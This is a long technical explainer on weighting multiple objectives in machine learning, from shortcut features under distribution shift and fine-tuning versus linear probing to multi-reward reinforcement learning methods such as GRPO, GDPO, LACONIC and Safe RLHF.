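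Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked whether last-layer retraining works because it finds the maximum-margin classifier. That did not seem to be the reason, since the last layer had not reached that classifier even after ten times the usual number of steps. Retraining helped when the held-out set was better balanced than the original training data, and otherwise gave little or no improvement. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found on medical data that retraining could improve accuracy on the worst groups while leaving the model open to misleading clues.

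### From groups of examples to whole objectives

All of these experiments weighted examples within one task, but weights between tasks can lose their effect too. If the street-scene network is large enough to fit both its class labels and its depth labels, the training losses no longer conflict, and the same network minimizes their weighted sum whether the weights are 1:1 or 100:1.

Zhai and colleagues' argument for squared error should extend to this case if the network behaves like a linear model, because each pair of a photograph and a label can count as a separate example. This is least certain for the shared encoder, which matters most, because its features change during training and objectives with high weights influence them more early on. Two networks that both fit every label could therefore still differ on new photographs if they were trained with different loss weights.

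If the objectives share no trainable parameters, as when Vali Zadeh and Tomforde trained only the final layers, the weights can only change how fast the model learns each objective. Under plain gradient descent, an objective with a weight of 0.1 takes ten times as many steps to reach a given loss as it would with a weight of 1.

Whether the weights lose their effect also depends on the kind of loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, contrasts regression, which has exact fits at finite parameter values, with classification, where the parameters keep growing and only their direction converges. In a network trained on both depth and classification, the depth loss can reach zero and stop contributing while the classification loss still gives the encoder a weak gradient.

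Some dynamic weights lose their effect even faster. If each example on the line were its own objective and training divided each loss by its current value, θ would grow linearly with the number of steps instead of logarithmically, so the boundary would return to the middle far sooner than with static weights.

Many joint networks never fit their training data exactly, because depth labels are noisy, the same sentence has several good translations, and engineers often stop training early. Xin and colleagues' small translation models could still trade errors on one task for errors on another at the end of training, whereas Kurin and colleagues' face network without regularization came close to the theoretical case of an exact fit. An engineer can check which case applies by looking at each training loss separately. If one is still well above zero, and raising its weight makes the others rise,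 the weights still affect the balance between objectives.

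## Why a closer fit can do worse when the data change

A network can fit its training data too closely by memorizing noise, such as wrong labels, or by relying on patterns that hold only in the training data. A validation set usually reveals memorized noise. Suppose a simple rule always gives the true label, but 10% of the recorded labels are wrong at random. A network that learns the rule matches 90% of new recorded labels. One that memorizes the training labels and copies the label of the most similar example matches only 82%, because the copied label and the new label agree only when both are right (0.9 × 0.9) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1). Early stopping can use this lower validation score to end training.

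Relying on a pattern that holds only in the training data raises the validation score, because the validation set contains the same pattern. It lowers performance only after a distribution shift.

### A shortcut that beats the stable feature

Suppose a network must tell buses from other vehicles, and half the vehicles are buses. In the training city, shape gives the right answer 90% of the time and colour 95%, because most buses there are red. Shape is a stable feature, meaning it works equally well everywhere. Colour is a shortcut that can fail in another city, where red may be as common on vans as on buses, or the buses may be blue and the vans red.

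| Rule | Training city | Colour uninformative | Colour reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Follow shape | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Giving the network both features does not help. If the two make their mistakes independently, only colour is right on 9.5% of vehicles in the training city, and only shape is right on 4.5%. The most accurate rule therefore follows colour whenever they disagree, and it still scores 95%.

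In the training city, the best possible combination of the two features has a cross-entropy loss of 0.12, against 0.33 for shape alone. Where colour is uninformative, the combination's loss rises to 0.79, while shape alone stays at 0.33. The combination then does worse than answering "50%" every time, which would give a loss of 0.69.

More photographs from the same city would not change this, since going by colour would still be right 95% of the time. In Grosse's earlier example, validation gave no basis for choosing between two rules, whereas here it favours the wrong one. Group DRO can counter the shortcut by raising the weight of non-red buses, but only if the training set contains enough of them and someone has labelled the groups.

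Whether a closer fit helps or hurts on shifted data depends on how far the shortcut's accuracy falls. If colour were right 92% of the time in the new city, following it would still be more accurate than following shape.

### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data usually rises together

In many real datasets, the model that does best on familiar data (new examples from the training distribution) also does best on shifted data. For *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. After they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, the points often fell close to a straight line. The table shows R², which is 1 for a perfect line.

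| Training data | Shifted data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | A re-creation of the test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | A re-creation of the test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

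Most models still lost accuracy on the shifted data, but they kept roughly the same ranking. Miller and colleagues also tested networks on the small photographs after every epoch. With longer training, a network's accuracy on the original and shifted data improved together, following the same linear trend.

Their clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which models must find tumours. The shifted images come from a hospital missing from the training data, and hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar images ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained large even when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs.

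### When the relation reverses

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked more closely at the tumour images in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining, froze all but the last layer, and retrained that layer for 1 to 10 epochs with ten seeds each. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on images from the new hospital. The number of epochs caused most of this variation.

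The differences in accuracy on familiar data were small, so the researchers also trained sets of 24 last layers with a second loss that had a fixed weight of 10. This loss penalized the layers for relying on the same features. The resulting models varied much more in their accuracy on familiar data. As that accuracy increased, accuracy at the new hospital rose up to a point and then fell.

The reversal disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for 10 epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical band because the models had similar accuracy on familiar data but widely varying accuracy on shifted data. A study that trains every model for the same time, or keeps only those with the best validation score, can therefore miss the trade-off.

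Reversals appeared to some extent on four of five other datasets. On bird photographs with misleading backgrounds and on research papers from different years, the epoch with the best accuracy on familiar data was often a poor choice for the shifted data.

They explain the two sets of results by the size of the shift. When the shift is mild, most patterns still hold, and accuracy rises on both familiar and shifted data. When it is larger, some patterns fail, and models with the same validation score perform differently on the shifted data. When it is larger still, the patterns that help most in training become misleading, and models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data. This ordering is informal, and nobody knows how common reversals are. The trade-off is also not a fixed limit, since methods that build in knowledge about the tissue images beat the best of these models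 on both kinds of data.

Noisy labels can also produce a reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that wrong labels combined with many irrelevant input features are enough to make accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data move in opposite directions. To fit a wrong label, a model has to use something that sets that example apart. It can use irrelevant features for this, so memorizing noise can increase its reliance on shortcuts. This may reduce accuracy only a little on familiar data, where those features keep their usual values, but much more when they change.

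### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Many models are pretrained on a large, varied dataset and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower one. The pretrained network may already have features that work on shifted data. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared fine-tuning the whole network with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Averaged over ten distribution shifts, fine-tuning scored higher than linear probing on familiar data (85% vs. 83%) but lower on shifted data (59% vs. 66%).

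For example, suppose a network predicts v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and the correct answer is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 0.5, which is correct except for scale. The last layer, v, starts at 0. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always 0, perhaps because it measures something that appears only at night and the data were collected during the day.

Linear probing changes only v, which settles at 2. The prediction is then x₁ + x₂, correct by day and by night.

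Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together but not b₂, whose gradient is zero because x₂ = 0. With very small steps, training ends at v = 0.94 and b₁ = 1.06, whose product is 1, so every daytime prediction is right. But for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the network predicts 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.47 instead of 1, because v now fits the larger daytime feature and the night-time feature has not grown to match.

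Early stopping does not help here, because the night-time prediction climbs from 0 to 0.47 during training and never gets closer to 1 than that. Kumar and colleagues proved a general version of this for two-layer linear networks, assuming good pretrained features and a large shift. In their experiments with real networks that met these conditions, fine-tuning never matched linear probing on shifted data during training.

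The remedy they studied is to do linear probing first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, v is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so the error is zero and nothing changes. Across the ten shifts, this order beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on familiar data and 10 on shifted data. It also changed the features 10 to 100 times less. When the pretrained features were poorer or the shift was slight, ordinary fine-tuning could beat linear probing on both kinds of data.

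### Averaging the old and new parameters

Another remedy works after training has ended. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, started with CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and their captions on the web and can classify images without any fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on ImageNet and then averaged each parameter with its old value:

new parameters = (1 − α) × pretrained + α × fine-tuned

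With α = 0.5, each parameter is halfway between the two. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over five shifted test sets, which include sketches, sculptures and objects in unusual positions.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned, all layers | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Average of the two, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |

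The averaged model did best in both columns, so fitting ImageNet more closely did not have to make a model less robust.

Averaging the parameters of two unrelated networks usually gives a model no better than chance. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned network started from the pretrained one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between their parameters. When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. Each model tends to be more confident on the data it handles better, so when the two disagree there, the average more often matches its prediction. It is still unclear why accuracy stays high along the line when the whole network is fine-tuned.

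Training settings that give similar accuracy on familiar data can give very different accuracy on shifted data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for 10 epochs at learning rates of 0.00003 and 0.000003. ImageNet accuracy differed by 0.3 points between the two, but accuracy on shifted data differed by as much as 8 points. They also tried a loss term that penalizes distance from the pretrained parameters, but no weight on that penalty did better than averaging the pretrained and fine-tuned parameters with the best α. Testing another α also requires no retraining.

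The method needs a pretrained model that can already do the task to some degree, and these experiments covered only image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied it to a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on reasoning problems. The averaged model kept the varied answers of an early checkpoint and the accuracy of a late one, and it needed less data when trained further with reinforcement learning.

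### When longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage through fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open one-billion-parameter language model, saved during pretraining on 3 trillion tokens. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning on examples of helpful conversation, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token model on an instruction-following test, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, it fell to the level of the 1.5-trillion-token checkpoint.

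Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that model may not have been trained for long enough. The small model began to decline at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while 3 trillion is only about 430 per parameter for the larger one.

To find the cause, the researchers pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise to the finished parameters. The same amount of noise harmed models more the longer they had been pretrained. As pretraining lengthened, the loss on ordinary web text after adding noise first fell, then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting but sometimes left the model worse at the new task.

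The theory uses a linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but noise in the parameters then raises it by c × σ, where c grows with the size of the noise. If c = 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and the noise raises it by 1, for a net improvement. For a feature of strength 0.2, the loss falls by 0.04 and then rises by 0.1. Late in pretraining only weak features remain, so learning each one slightly lowers the loss before the noise is added but raises the loss measured afterward.

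*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that longer pretraining made small vision models more stable under fine-tuning but did not consistently do so for language models. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) reports that overtrained models are a poor base for further pretraining, and that models trained from scratch eventually overtake them.

### Is the number of tokens to blame?

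Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of the problem to the learning rate, which engineers usually lower towards the end of pretraining. In ordinary gradient descent, sharpness tends to climb to about 2 divided by the learning rate, so a lower rate lets the model settle in a sharper region, where a step of the same size does more damage.

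The developers of two of the language models examined had held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end, which helped to separate its effect from that of the token count. Sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate fell. In one of the two models, which had three billion parameters, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same time.

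The learning rate in fine-tuning matters too. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four one-billion-parameter models to the same training loss at different learning rates, and the models trained at higher rates lost more of their general skills. As steps get larger, drift from the pretrained features grows in proportion to step size but the reduction in loss does not, so reaching a given loss in large steps causes more drift.

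The evidence on pretraining is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and they did not measure how well the fine-tuned models followed new instructions. It also does not fully rule out the token count as a cause. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, and those trained on more tokens were still more fragile. However, longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so that experiment cannot fully separate the effect of token count from that of low learning rates.

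If sharpness is the problem, reducing it during pretraining should help. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested this with more than 80 pretraining runs and 3,500 fine-tuning experiments. At the same fine-tuning loss, sharpness-aware minimization cut forgetting by 80% after fine-tuning on code. Using it only late in training reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

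### A weight schedule between two objectives

Ordinary fine-tuning is an abrupt change of loss weights. The pretraining loss goes from a weight of 1 to 0, and the new loss from 0 to 1. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, replaced the jump with a schedule:

L = (1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × new loss

Here α is a loss weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a chosen number of steps and then stays at 1. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B from several pretraining checkpoints. With the abrupt switch, results got worse as pretraining lengthened, as Springer and colleagues had found. With the gradual schedule, results held steady or improved. On one of the two instruction datasets, the last checkpoint, supposedly the most overtrained, gave the best result of all.

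A static mix, which kept a fixed share of pretraining text throughout, also reduced the decline. For language models, keeping the old objective seems to matter more than changing its weight. Changing the weight had a clearer advantage in an image experiment, where Patil and colleagues adapted an ImageNet network to new picture styles. They compared fading out the ImageNet loss with holding it at a fixed weight and then dropping it, and used the loss for the same fraction of training in both cases. Fading it out gave better accuracy on the new styles.

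The fading must not last too long. In tests on scrambled images and labels, spreading it over all of training made results much worse because the old task kept interfering with the new one. The method also needs the old data or a substitute, and more computation at the start.

### Robustness as an objective with its own weight

Engineers can also add robustness to the loss directly. Invariant risk minimization does this by comparing several training environments, such as photographs from different cities, and penalizing the network if its predictions suit one environment better than another. The practical version multiplies the network's score by a number w, set to 1, and measures the slope of each environment's loss with respect to w. A slope of zero means that the network is neither too confident nor too cautious there. The total is

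L = Σ (loss in environment e + λ × squared slope in environment e)

where λ is the penalty weight.

Suppose the bus photographs come equally from two cities. Colour gives the right label 99% of the time in one city and 91% in the other, an average of 95%, and shape gives it 90% of the time in both. If a network predicts from colour with 95% confidence, its confidence is too low in the first city and too high in the second. The slopes for the two cities are −0.118 and 0.118, so the penalty is 0.028. A network that predicts from shape with 90% confidence has no penalty.

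| Rule | Losses added up | Penalty | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow colour | 0.40 | 0.028 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Follow shape | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A network that uses shape has the lower total loss only if λ is above about 9. But a very large λ causes a different failure if shape is not perfectly stable. If shape were right 91% of the time in one city and 89% in the other, it would also have a small penalty, and with λ above about 760, a network that always answers "50%" would have a lower total loss than one that uses shape.

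*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of the penalty weight λ as a multi-objective problem. The fit and the penalty often have conflicting gradients, and a weighted sum cannot reach the non-convex parts of their Pareto front. The paper also describes a failure that no weight can fix. In its example, the stable feature is wrong 10% of the time in both environments, while the shortcut is wrong 11% of the time in one and 40% in the other. The practical penalty is zero for the intended predictor, but also for another predictor that uses the shortcut and has a lower loss, so the intended predictor is not on the Pareto front. Adding the variance of the loss across environments as a third objective puts it back on the front.

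Their method, PAIR, first trains on the ordinary loss alone. It then recomputes the weights of all three objectives at each step, guided by preferences set in advance. These are typically 1 for the fit, 10 billion for the invariance penalty and a trillion for the variance. The table compares PAIR with the ordinary loss and with a fixed-weight sum of the same three objectives. Scores are accuracies in percent, except for wildlife, where they are F1 scores averaged over species.

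| Shifted test | Ordinary loss | Fixed weights | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 17.1 | 65.8 | 69.2 |
| Coloured digits, modified | 73.3 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 70.3 | 67.0 | 74.0 |
| Online comments, worst group | 56.0 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Satellite images, worst region | 32.3 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| Wildlife at new cameras | 30.8 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| Cell images from new experiments | 29.9 | 28.7 | 28.8 |

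The coloured digits experiment is a real version of the bus example. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test. The digit's shape allows 75% accuracy in all three. Training with the ordinary loss gave 17.1% test accuracy on this yes-or-no task, far below the 50% expected by chance.

Most of the gain there came from adding the robustness objectives, and recomputing their weights added a few points. Using the variance objective alone with a fixed weight gave 68.6%, almost as much as PAIR. On the modified digits, an extensive search over fixed weights did no better than PAIR, which needed no such search. On the tumour images, the differences were about as large as the variation between runs. On the wildlife and cell images, the ordinary loss did best, so adding a robustness penalty can make results worse.

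Choosing the weight is hard because models that rely on the shortcut score well on the usual validation set. When Chen and colleagues selected invariant risk minimization models by their accuracy on the training environments, the chosen model scored 9.9% on the reversed digits. When they also considered the penalties, the score rose to 24.2%, still well below chance, and accuracy on the other two environments fell by 5 to 8 points.

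*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) varied the weight on a similar penalty for pictures in several styles. Accuracy on a new style peaked at a weight of 0.01 and collapsed when the weight was too high, because the penalty removed useful information along with the differences in style. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found that invariant risk minimization filtered out several kinds of shortcut in text, such as dialect markers, even when many labels were wrong. But when the features carried real meaning, the penalty weight again needed careful calibration.

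### How much shift makes the closer fit a worse choice

A closer fit makes a model less robust when the training data contain a pattern that predicts better than the stable features but fails in use. The harm depends on how often the model meets shifted data. In the bus example, following colour instead of shape gains 5 points of accuracy on familiar vehicles and loses 40 where colour is uninformative. The two rules are equally accurate overall when one vehicle in nine comes from the new conditions, and shape is better above that share.

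The same arithmetic applies to the measured trade-offs. In Kumar and colleagues' averages, fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than linear probing on familiar data and 7 points lower on shifted data, so linear probing is better once shifted examples exceed about 22% of the total. For CLIP, fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.8 on the shifted sets, so it does worse overall once shifted examples exceed two thirds of the total. The averaged CLIP model beat both of the models that were averaged on both kinds of data, so it is the better choice whatever the share of shifted examples.

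## Several rewards and penalties in language-model training

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Answers often get more than one score. A maths answer may earn one reward for being correct and another for being short, and a chat model may be rewarded for being both helpful and harmless. Each reward is an objective like the ones in earlier sections, except that training tries to raise it rather than lower it.

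### A weighted sum and a penalty for drift

Some rewards are rules that a program can check, such as whether an answer has at most 4,000 tokens. Others come from a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. The simplest way to combine the rewards is a static weighted sum, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, which gives one number per answer.

Many recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For each token in an answer, the penalty is

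β × log(p_now / p_start)

where the two probabilities are the ones that the current model and the starting model give to that token. If the probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.4, the logarithm is 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the token costs 0.14. The average of the summed logarithms over many answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved. The penalty discourages answers that the starting model would almost never write, on which the reward model has had little training. It is one more objective, and β is its static weight.

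Static reward weights do not always steer a model in the intended direction. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained models to write formal descriptions of processes. Giving syntax 60% of the reward weight produced a syntax score of 0.662, compared with 0.926 under a reward that did not emphasize syntax. The researchers suggest that the uneven weights made the reward less informative and training less stable. The reward weights steered a Qwen model better than they did a Llama model.

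### Adding first and normalizing afterwards

Much current work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, is positive for answers that training should make more likely. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them up and then normalize the sum.

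*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) showed that this order loses information. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem, and each answer earns 1 point for being correct and 1 for being short.

| Answer | Correct | Short | Sum | Advantage if added first | Advantage if normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
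| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GRPO treats A, B and C alike, although only A is correct. GDPO normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, so A comes out ahead. (It also rescales the totals over the whole batch, which leaves their order unchanged.)

Dividing each reward by its own spread is a form of dynamic weighting that gives more weight to the reward on which the answers differ less. A reward of 0 or 1 varies least when nearly all or nearly none of the answers earn it. In the table, correctness gets more weight because one answer in four was correct, while half were short. If the two columns were swapped, the one short, wrong answer would get 0.63 and the two long, correct ones 0.37 each. Separate normalization also fails to tell answers apart when every answer in a group earns exactly one of the two rewards, because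 the two normalized scores cancel and every advantage is zero, as with GRPO.

In the experiments, GDPO mostly did better than GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that learned to call software tools reached an average accuracy of 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. All four figures are averages over five runs. On maths, the team trained three models and tested each on five benchmarks. Training with GDPO led to fewer overlong answers in all 15 cases and higher accuracy in 10, while GRPO led to higher accuracy in 4.

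The maths runs also show how an easy reward can crowd out a hard one. With both methods, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 made little difference to how many answers ran too long, but at 0.25 the number clearly rose. Liu and colleagues got a stronger effect by changing the reward itself, so that an answer earned the length point only if it was also correct. The table shows the results for a seven-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

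| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last row beats the starting model on accuracy. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement learning runs, supports making side rewards depend on correctness. None of its four GDPO-style runs beat a baseline that did this, and it concludes that the plain version, with five rewards, diluted the correctness signal. This is weak evidence against GDPO, because one run was unstable and another ran out of memory.

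### A weight that enforces a limit

Sometimes a developer wants to improve one objective and only needs the other to stay under a limit. The usual method is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight λ on the limited objective that rises while that objective's average is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, use this to control the length of answers. Each answer's score is its ordinary reward minus λ times the fraction by which it exceeds the limit, and answers within the limit pay nothing. After each batch, the multiplier changes to

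λ + η × (average length / limit − 1)

where η sets the speed, and λ stays between zero and a cap. Take a limit of 2,000 tokens, η = 0.2 and a starting λ of 0.20, with made-up average lengths. A correct answer earns 1 point, so at the start a correct answer of 3,000 tokens scores 1 − 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90.

| Step | Average length | Change in λ | New λ | Score of a correct 3,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
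| 1 | 3,000 | +0.10 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2,400 | +0.04 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1,600 | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The cap keeps long correct answers from scoring less than short wrong ones. If answers can be at most 4,000 tokens long, a correct answer of that length scores 1 − λ, which is less than the zero given to a short wrong answer if λ is above 1. The team also found that when the penalty kept falling as answers got shorter than the limit, the model moved towards extremely short answers, so answers within the limit receive no penalty.

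In step 2 the answers are already getting shorter, but λ still rises because their average length is over the limit. In step 3 they are well under the limit, and λ is still higher than at the start. Because λ adds up past violations, it tends to overshoot and oscillate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, compares this to an integral controller and describes a 2020 remedy that also reacts to the current violation and to how fast it is changing.

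Oscillation can also come from the shape of the trade-off. In the earlier example of three models, suppose the aim is the lowest class loss with a depth loss of at most 0.6. The balanced model C is the best choice, but for any fixed λ, either A or B has the lowest weighted sum. A trainer that always found the minimum would therefore jump to B when λ rose above 1 and back to A when λ fell below 1.

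On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, LACONIC averaged 50.3% accuracy over four maths benchmarks, with 2,462 tokens per answer. The original model scored 51.1% with 5,176 tokens, and a method with a fixed length penalty scored 47.2% with 3,277. The main comparison includes only one setting of the fixed penalty, so it does not show how well a tuned penalty would perform. LACONIC's answers on the benchmarks averaged more than its 2,000-token limit, which the method enforces only on training problems.

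Once a multiplier settles, training is the same as with a static weight of that value. The developer still has to choose a number, but a limit of 2,000 tokens is easier to choose than a weight of 0.3.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to helpfulness and harmlessness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compared answers once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall judgement. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmfulness comparisons, and designed the cost model to give positive values to harmful answers.

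Their multiplier follows a slightly different rule:

log λ_new = log λ + α × λ × (average cost − limit)

Using the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive. The combined objective is also divided by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not increase the size of the updates.

"Safe RLHF" applied three rounds of training to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. On the paper's test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model more helpful than the original. These gains came from the whole procedure, which, before the second and third rounds, included collecting new prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In the third round the model was already safe enough, and training mainly kept it safe while raising helpfulness.

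To isolate the effect of the dynamic weight, Dai and colleagues compared it with seven static weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluations. Comparing against several static weights is fairer than comparing against equal weights alone, but the grid was coarse, with nothing between 2 and 5, and did not include the multiplier's final value.

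The limit applies to the average cost, so sufficiently safe answers can offset harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that a model will meet the limit. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) used multipliers to train models to follow the right format 99% of the time and reach a minimum accuracy of 75% to 95%, depending on model size. The models met these thresholds on the training set but fell slightly short in evaluation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty instead of a changing multiplier.

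### Reward weights that change during training

Other recent methods try to find the best balance during training, without enforcing a limit. They mostly use signals from the training batch, unlike supervised fine-tuning methods that set weights from validation scores.

*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, on the reasoning that the model has little left to learn from a reward on which all answers score about the same. For example, a reward with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.02 has a ratio of 0.022, and one with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.5, so the second receives 96% of the weight. Scores from an unreliable judge also stay spread out, so this rule could keep favouring noise.

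*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) first sets each reward's static weight to 1 divided by its standard deviation, so that widely spread rewards get less weight, and then doubles the weight of the most important reward.

SAW improved tool calling only slightly. With a three-billion-parameter model, it raised GRPO's accuracy from 36.27% to 36.35% and GDPO's from 35.58% to 36.62%. It added less than 3% to the time per step, while a method that needs a gradient for each reward added 159% to 189%. He and colleagues used equal weights as their static baseline and did not search for better ones. Without SAW, GDPO did worse than GRPO, whereas NVIDIA found the opposite with a model of the same size on an earlier version of the benchmark. Differences of about one point therefore seem too small to rank these methods.

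Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the gradient-based method in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. It raises the weight of a reward whose gradient is large or points in a similar direction to the gradients of the others. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and compared the method with three sets of static weights. The table shows their results with GRPO, averaged over each run's Pareto-optimal checkpoints, with weights listed in the order accuracy, conciseness, clarity.

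| Weights | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Static: equal | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Static: 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

In this paper, the training settings mattered as much as the weighting method. In one comparison, dynamic weights gave answers about a fifth shorter than static weights did, at the same accuracy. Another experiment used the third set of static weights with a different learning-rate schedule and a few other changes. It reached an accuracy of 0.837 with 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970, almost exactly the dynamic result.

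The other experiment tested a simpler method, which multiplies the whole reward by a larger factor whenever the model has just extended its Pareto front. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a factor common to all answers cancels. Accuracy still rose from 0.832 to 0.850 with one set of weights, probably because results vary between runs. Lu and colleagues also found that dynamic weights helped little with two other models, for which shortening answers always reduced accuracy.

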